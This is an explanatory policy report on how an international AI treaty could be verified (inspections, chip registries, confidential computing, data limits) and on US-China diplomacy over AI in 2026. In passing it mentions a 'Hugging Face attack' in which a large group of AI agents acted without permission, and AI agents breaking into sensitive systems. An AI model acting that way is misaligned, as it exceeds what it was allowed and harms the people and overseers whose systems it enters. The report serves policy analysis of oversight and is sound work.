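A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might report it. A treaty could protect and reward those who do, and let inspectors interview staff about their work. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple to set up because they need no new technology and have precedents.

The chance that a whistleblower will expose a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 informed staff would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 20 staff, the chance would be 18 per cent. In practice, employees' decisions to report are not independent, since a government can select the most loyal people or threaten all their families at once. As AI does more of the research, fewer people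 may need to know about the project.

### Can inspectors protect secrets?

Inspectors who examined a model's weights, training data and code could pass them to a competitor or an army, and the weights may be worth billions of dollars. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons partly to protect commercial and defence secrets, so governments are likely to take this risk seriously.

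One way to check compliance without exposing a developer's secrets is to have a program examine them and output only a result, such as whether a model passed a test. The developer and the inspectors would agree on the program and help secure the machines it ran on. The developer would guard the building and control what information left it, while the inspectors would supply the computers and make sure nobody had tampered with them.

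Limits on outgoing data protect model weights well because the files are so large. A model with a trillion two-byte parameters takes up two trillion bytes. If only a million bytes could leave the building each day, stealing it would take about 5,500 years. The limits do much less to protect a new training method, which a person could describe in a paragraph. To protect the method, the developer would have to check the content of any outgoing report as well as its length.

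The technology exists in an early form. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the machine's owner cannot read it, in a trial with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Ansari warns that the versions available on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across many chips, such as frontier training. A trial between cooperative partners is also much easier than one between hostile states.

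Monitoring devices also raise the fear that they could be used to spy on or sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs that both sides inspect, and taking random samples apart to check for hidden parts. Inspectors could also have escorts throughout their visits, as nuclear inspectors do.

Military sites are the hardest places to inspect. A government might refuse to say even where its chips are, since an enemy could bomb them. The United States and the Soviet Union did share the locations of nuclear bases, so this risk does not always prevent disclosure. But a military is unlikely to let foreigners examine the code it uses for intelligence or targeting.

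Scher and Thiergart describe a verification method that needs no access to code. Chips would be in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and monitor the site, but not see what the chips compute. This might suit some military data centres, although it would limit how the military could use its chips.

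If a treaty exempted military sites altogether, inspectors would have to assume the worst about them. An exempt site with 100,000 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 29 days, however carefully the country accounted for its civilian chips.

### Distributed training, inference and smaller models

The chips used to train a model no longer have to be in the same building. Ansari cites companies that have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the methods can work at frontier scale. If they can, sites that each look unimportant could together exceed a computing limit. Slow connections between chips would also be a weaker safeguard, because newer methods need far less communication.

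Scher and Thiergart respond that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for large buildings. A registry works wherever the chips are, as long as it includes nearly all of them. The scholar Milton Mueller doubts that this is possible. According to Ansari, he sees AI computing as simply distributed computing, so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. His objection is weaker while frontier training depends on specialised chips, but would be much stronger if consumer hardware became good enough for that training.

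Limits on training also do not cover inference, the running of a finished model, even though extra compute at that stage can improve the model's answers. To verify a rule about inference, inspectors would need to know where every copy of the model was. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and monitoring those closely. That could work for a company's most valuable model, but not for models whose weights are already public.

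Developers can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one through distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's answers. The small model might have many of the large model's skills while staying far below a compute limit. If a company exceeded the limit when training the large model but never released it, checks on training would still catch it, while checks on released products would miss it. But if the large model was trained legally before the treaty, developers could go on making small ones from it.

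Lowering the limit enough to cover every dangerous small model would affect many harmless projects in universities and companies. Baker and colleagues deliberately restrict their six layers to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. This makes the system less intrusive, but some dangerous uses of AI may need much less computing power.

### How much is ready?

Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. The table compares some of those ratings with other assessments.

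| Method | Ansari's rating | Other assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites | Usable now | Scher and Thiergart agree, if states grant access |
| Monitoring power use | Usable now for rough detection | Baker and colleagues want better sensors and analysis for compute accounting |
| Checking chip location by software | Near-term | CSET considers it feasible but limited |
| Checking training records | Needs research | Baker and colleagues want better tests for false records |
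| Secure metering on chips | Needs research | Baker and colleagues expect severe security problems |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run by code | Speculative | Not compared |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Not rated, as they are not hardware | Baker and colleagues say they need little preparation |

Ansari found that the measures most useful for a treaty tend to be the least mature. Ansari took the ratings from published work and chose the more cautious one when sources disagreed.

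Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long term. They found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, and think states could eventually have six meaningful layers of evidence. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until these have been substantially researched and tested. Their study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

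Scher and Thiergart are the most confident that verification could work soon. They judge that states could probably verify many agreements even if governments needed them very quickly, although most of the methods they reviewed require years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors with enough access can do by hand some of what technology might later do remotely. For example, a guard and a camera can confirm that a chip has not moved, without any new feature inside the chip.

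None of the three reviews reports a full trial against a government that was trying to cheat, so their conclusions rest largely on engineering judgement. Pilot projects could improve the evidence before a treaty exists. For example, two friendly countries could each try to hide small, harmless training runs from the other's inspectors and publish how often they succeeded.

The slowest measures may arrive after the limits they were meant to enforce are obsolete. Ansari cites an estimate that secure functions on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would by then need only about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A thousand of today's chips could do the smaller computation in about half a day. An agreement in the next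 few years would have to rely mainly on inspectors inside data centres, and governments would have to be willing to admit them.

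## Would the United States, China and other states agree?

Inspections would matter most in the United States and China, where most frontier developers work. By early December 2026, neither government had offered to admit foreign inspectors or accepted a limit on AI development. But they had agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, and their presidents had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

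Dafoe conjectured in 2018 that states would be more likely to cooperate on advanced AI if they had a strong interest in an agreement, already trusted each other, had similar ideas of what the agreement should say and could easily verify compliance. Cooperation would also be more likely if neither side had much to gain from cheating and if a state that kept its word would not risk much if the other cheated. That risk depends partly on the cheat's breakout time.

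### The American position

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, describes AI as a contest for global dominance. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control."

After his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The same objection would apply directly to inspections, which would require both countries to open their data centres.

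Trump's position in November was less clear. At a summit in Shenzhen, China, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day or two later he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but gave no details. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to international organisations and would consider a deal between two governments. In that case, his administration would be less likely to accept a world body that certifies countries than an agreement with China alone.

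### The Chinese position

China's official texts are much more favorable to global governance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In its action plan of July 2025, it supports the UN as the main forum and promises to help developing countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization grew out of the same policy. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control.

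China also has an interest in catching up with the United States. An agreement that froze AI at its present level would keep Chinese companies behind, but one that ended American chip controls would help them. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) that China needs to stop the "spiral" of new export controls. Chinese negotiators could therefore ask for chips in return for safety commitments, which American officials would see as helping a rival catch up.

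None of China's official texts offers foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres. China gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN has no power to inspect those centres. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that China has also been courting other countries with openly released models. This policy gives poorer countries useful technology, but it would make a later agreement harder to enforce because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

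### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but published no agreement. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration began its own dialogue in September 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places it within consultations on trade. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. It said it respected Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", but did not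 adopt the term itself, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations gives senior officials regular reasons to meet, but a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the talks. Treasury secretaries and trade negotiators also have no command over the military.

The incident channel is still loosely defined. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The second question matters because the channel only works if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

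Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The summit's main reported result was the understanding on military AI. Bessent said on television that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

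That understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but weaker in form. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The governments have not said what counts as a major action, how much a human must do, or how either could monitor the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds might comply with the wording without exercising much judgement.

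UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. In early December it was unclear whether that round had taken place or what it had produced. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Rating the six conditions

The table compares Dafoe's judgements with a new rating for late 2026. "Unfavourable" means that he thought AI was less suited to cooperation than other fields in that respect.

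| Condition | Dafoe in 2018 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mutual interest | Possibly favourable, if both sides came to fear a race | Stronger on accidents and misuse, weak on slowing down |
| Trust | Relatively favourable | Worse, despite the presidents' friendly meetings |
| Consensus on content | Unfavourable | Better on incidents and human control, missing on limits |
| Easy verification | Unfavourable, but research might help | Better plans, no access |
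| Low risk from betrayal | Unfavourable, but research might help | Worse |
| Weak incentives to cheat | Unfavourable | Worse for limits on development, better for narrow deals |

Mutual interest in an agreement has grown because the dangers are easier to see. Officials saw in the Hugging Face attack what a large group of agents can do without permission, and Trump said in November that the technology "may be too super". But he also calls it almost completely good, and a government that expects to win the AI race has less reason to stop.

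Whether a government should prefer an agreement to a race can depend on how likely it thinks it is to win. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, a reliable agreement at 60, a rival's victory at 20 and a disaster at 0. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning when there is no disaster, racing is worth 92 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the risk of disaster, and it should prefer the agreement only if *d* is above about 35 per cent. If it thinks its chance is 50 per cent, racing is worth 60 × (1 − *d*), and any risk of disaster makes the agreement better.

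The United States might therefore become more interested in an agreement if its lead shrank. But a smaller lead could also frighten the government into racing harder, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, especially if nobody had a workable agreement to offer.

Eight years of tariffs and chip controls have damaged trust between the United States and China. Dafoe thought relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on chip exports to several countries and on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A scandal over the former Nvidia chief Jensen Huang and a suspected Chinese agent increased suspicion, though China calls the spying allegations a smear. It helps that the presidents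 have met three times in 2026 and praise each other warmly, but Trump has only about two years left in office, and a treaty would have to last much longer.

The US and Chinese governments are closer to agreeing on what a narrow agreement should contain, since both accept incident alerts and human control of major military decisions. Neither has publicly proposed a compute limit to the other. Plans for verifying an agreement are better than in 2018, when work on verification had barely begun, but inspectors still have no access to either country's frontier data centres.

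The risk from betrayal has probably increased. Dafoe thought this risk would be lower if everyone could predict that the next systems would not be transformative, but this is harder to predict when AI helps build its successors. In the invented example, a one-in-four chance that the rival would cheat and win lowers the agreement's value from 60 to 50. The leading government would then prefer the agreement only if the risk of disaster from racing were above about 46 per cent.

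Incentives to cheat have also grown, because frontier AI now brings in large revenues and can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. These incentives are weaker for narrow agreements, because a government gains little by hiding an accident its rival is about to discover, and no commander wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake.

### What can Europe and the middle powers do?

European governments and many middle powers want binding oversight, as the declaration led by Finland and Norway shows. Singapore has raised the idea of a UN convention. These governments could use access to their markets to press for binding oversight. The EU can already order a dangerous model off a market of about 450 million people.

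But the United States can retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Europe buys most of its AI chips and much of its cloud computing from American companies. A ban on an American model would be easier to sustain if Japan, India, Brazil and others joined it, since their companies would then face the same disadvantage as European ones.

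The chip supply chain looks like a stronger source of leverage. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies dominate parts of it, could in theory refuse to supply any country that rejected inspections. Using that power against the United States would be very hard, because ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American military support. So far governments have mostly used this power against China, under American pressure.

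China can retaliate too. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

Middle powers can also avoid choosing a side. Australia joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains in November 2026. UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見* reports that within days it agreed with China to hold a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use. Countries with links to both powers could compare incident reports from each and host talks or trial inspections.

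The UN's new AI bodies cannot slow AI development themselves. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the brakes "sit with a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host ...". Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator, calls persuading the United States to invest political effort in the UN "an extremely uphill task". He expects no chance to strengthen the new bodies until their review in 2027 or 2028.

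### Four strategies short of a broad treaty

A government that doubts a treaty is possible can try to keep its country's lead in AI. Supporters argue that the leader can set the rules and has more time to work on safety, which fits the race model. This argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead to take precautions, but Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. Chip controls may also speed up Chinese development of substitutes. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own, though he thinks the Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

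The threat of sabotage would instead discourage any country from seeking AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If one state sought dominance, its rivals would spy on the project and then disrupt it, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could attack the data centre's power supply or bomb the building.

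The idea doesn't require trust or a signed treaty, and large data centres are easy to find and vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already close to this position. They propose that states make it more stable by saying clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and perhaps allowing inspections.

Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, which is usually obvious. A state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeded, when nobody could be sure how close it was. AI research advances through many experiments, so there may be no single training run whose destruction would stop it, and a state could hide some of the work. Each side might also blame the other for an ordinary breakdown. The threat of sabotage could still support a treaty by making a secret project less attractive, but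 used alone it seems more dangerous than nuclear deterrence.

Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay on 22 November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Deterrence might stop a rival's project, but it would not help a country control such a system once it had built one.

A coalition of allies would pool its members' advantages. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply chain, gain a decisive lead and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. The declaration that Australia signed is a modest step in this direction. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) lists the United States' other partners as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, India, the United Kingdom, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.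 They plan working groups on supply chains and AI security. The list omits the EU, as well as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies are hardest to replace.

Such a coalition could agree on safety standards faster than the UN, but it would also confirm Chinese fears of exclusion. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded to the declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and rejecting closed "small circles". If the coalition gained a decisive lead, China would have to trust its promise to share, much as the Soviet Union was supposed to trust the Baruch Plan.

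Limited deals require much less of states. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their navies, while both continued to build weapons. Comparable AI deals could cover incident alerts, nuclear command or attacks on hospitals and power grids. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks on such deals, but calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

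Narrow agreements are compatible with the other three strategies, since even a country determined to win the race does not want an accidental war. But they wouldn't slow the race, and governments could use them as an excuse to do nothing more.

### Do experts and the public agree more than governments?

Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese researchers such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines including a ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

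Such meetings are rare. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, counted eight unofficial or semi-official AI dialogues between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, two of which focused on frontier safety. The participants also chose to come, so their agreement is little evidence of what generals or trade officials would accept.

Unofficial talks can still prepare official ones. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler argues that American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control and helped spread it to the Soviet Union, making possible the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. This process took more than a decade, and both governments eventually had their own reasons to sign.

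Public opinion in many countries favours caution. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) surveyed 25 countries, not including China. A median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. In the United States, 50 per cent were more concerned. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, which suggests that neither country could easily write the rules for everyone else.

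Americans also say they would accept slower progress. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that year, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, and few people have thought much about the subject, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the general direction.

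In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI products, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. People can see great benefits in AI and still want it regulated.

None of these surveys asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors or a smaller lead over a rival. Voters may also act on more immediate concerns. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters from both parties opposed unlimited data-centre construction, which many communities dislike because of noise and pollution. Their opposition could slow the industry without making the government more likely to agree to a treaty.

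### Would a serious accident help?

After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention requiring early warning of accidents that might cross borders. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the power plants themselves until 1994. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but the American and Soviet arsenals continued to grow.

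The events of 2026 so far fit this pattern. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but Trump refused to slow development. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects deadly AI mistakes in war to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Waiting for such an error would be a terrible plan, and a disaster severe enough to change every government's mind might be too severe to recover from.

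A shock can also start a race. Dafoe gives the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, launched by the Soviet Union in 1957. American intelligence had expected the launch and President Eisenhower did not want a space race, but within months public alarm had changed US technology policy. Governments might seek common rules after an AI disaster that looked like a failure that could happen to anyone, but they would probably spend more on their own AI if the disaster looked like proof that a rival had a powerful new weapon.

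The first few hours after an incident could determine whether a government interprets it as an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to show the other that it had not ordered an attack. The incident channel could provide one if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to exchange, such as the agents' logs and proof that they had been shut down. They could test the procedure with a simulated incident, without revealing a model's weights or accepting limits on training.
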